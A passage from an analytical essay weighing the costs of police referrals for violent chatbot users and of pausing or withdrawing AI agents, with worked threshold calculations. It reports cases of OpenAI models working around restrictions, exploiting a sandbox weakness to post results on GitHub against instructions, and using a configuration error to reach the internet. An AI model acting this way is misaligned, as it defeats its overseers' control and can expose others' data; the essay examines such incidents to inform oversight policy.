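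The threshold depends most on how likely a referral is to prevent an attack. Suppose a mistaken referral costs $20,000 in police time, legal fees and distress, and a mass shooting does $100 million of harm. Putting a price on deaths is uncomfortable, but any standard for referral implies one. If a referral has a 5% chance of preventing the attack, it averts $5 million of harm on average, and the threshold is 0.4%. At that threshold, operators would report about 250 harmless people for each real attacker. If the police already know the person and a referral has only a 0.1% chance of changing the outcome, the threshold is 17%.

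Giving ten times as much weight to the harm to innocent people would raise the 0.4% only to 3.8%, which is still low for a decision that sends officers to someone's door. Critics could also fairly object that the calculation omits people who would stop confiding in a chatbot, including some it might have calmed down. Israel National News reports that OpenAI weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress of involving the police unnecessarily.

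Even a threshold of 0.4% is hard to reach with software alone. Suppose ten of a service's 500 million users plan an attack in a given year. Software that flags nine of them and one in every 100,000 harmless users would raise about 5,000 false alarms, and only 0.18% of its alarms would be real. If reviewers dismissed nine in ten of the false alarms and none of the real ones, 1.8% of the remaining alarms would be real. That would take only about 14 reviews a day, so human review before contacting the police is clearly worthwhile here, although the police would still contact about 500 harmless people a year.

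CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) quotes Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, who expects OpenAI's stricter reporting to flag more innocent users. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this yet. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), but gave no breakdown by outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter. The company plans to publish its first report on these cases in early 2027.

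Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. They go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that, according to OpenAI, reviews them and sends them to the police. One user can account for several reports. Software can compare a picture with known illegal ones, whereas a violent conversation might be a threat, a short story or a question about the news.

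OpenAI is also adding milder steps. Bot Mutiny reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. A novelist who loses a chat this way can start another, so OpenAI needs much less certainty to take these steps than to ban an account. But they may do little to stop a determined person, as the second Tumbler Ridge account suggests.

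British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's claims are unproven, but the prospect of such lawsuits gives operators a reason to refer more people. Wrongly referred users are less likely to sue, partly because they may never learn who reported them. The province's premier, David Eby, has called for a national threshold, according to Fortune (2026). A legal standard could account for the harm from both missed threats and wrong referrals, including harm that operators have little reason to consider.

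### Stopping an AI agent

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, sometimes for days. Their developer can flag a session for human review, pause it, withdraw the model from all users, or stop training its most capable models. Each step affects more people than the one before.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI staff used for long tasks. After the model repeatedly worked around restrictions, OpenAI withdrew it, added safeguards and restored limited access. Software can now pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

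The cost of a mistaken pause depends mainly on whether the agent can resume where it stopped. Suppose that stopping an agent that is doing something harmful averts $20,000 of damage. If a mistaken pause delays the work by an hour and costs $50, pausing is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 0.25%. If the agent loses two days of work worth $5,000 and has to start again, the threshold rises to 20%. A developer that saves the agent's progress regularly can therefore pause it on much weaker evidence. Some tasks also need a safe stopping point, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files, for example, may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

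OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately cautious and has since adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It doesn't say how many pauses were mistaken. The user who decides whether to resume also wants the work finished, and may not bear the damage if the agent harms someone else. When a pause concerns other people's systems, someone without a stake in the task should decide whether to resume.

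Even a short delay in stopping an AI agent can let it do something that can't be undone. In one test, OpenAI's model was looking for a faster way to train a small language model and had instructions to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. The public benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in the barrier that kept it off the internet and posted its method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cited it. The leak did little harm because it concerned a training technique. If the model had posted customers' data, other people would likewise have seen it before OpenAI closed the submission.

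When OpenAI withdrew the model, it already knew the model had misbehaved, but it had to estimate the chance of something worse before the safeguards were ready. Suppose 1,000 employees each lose $200 a day without the model, and the repairs take 15 working days. Withdrawing it costs $3 million. If that would avert a $50 million incident, withdrawal is worthwhile when the chance of the incident is above about 6%. The developer can't later count its mistakes as it can with laptops, because it never finds out what the model would have done if left in use.

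OpenAI went further in September 2026, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company paused training of its most capable models, tightened security and resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI might have found the same flaws while training continued, but at greater risk.

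A developer doesn't have to choose the length of such a pause in advance. Suppose each day costs $5 million in idle computers and delayed products, and a serious escape would do $1 billion of damage. Another day is worthwhile if that day's work reduces the chance of an escape by at least half a percentage point. The first few days may easily do that if engineers are still finding serious flaws. Once they find only trivial ones, the developer should resume.

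People other than the developer might bear much of the $1 billion in damage. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If the developer bears only $200 million of the damage and ignores the rest, it will require each day of the pause to reduce the chance of an escape by 2.5 percentage points instead of 0.5, and will resume too early. Ignoring other people's losses has the opposite effect on account bans, where outsiders bear most of the harm from wrongful action, so the operator acts too readily. With AI agents, outsiders may bear most of the harm from a failure to act, which makes the developer too slow to stop.
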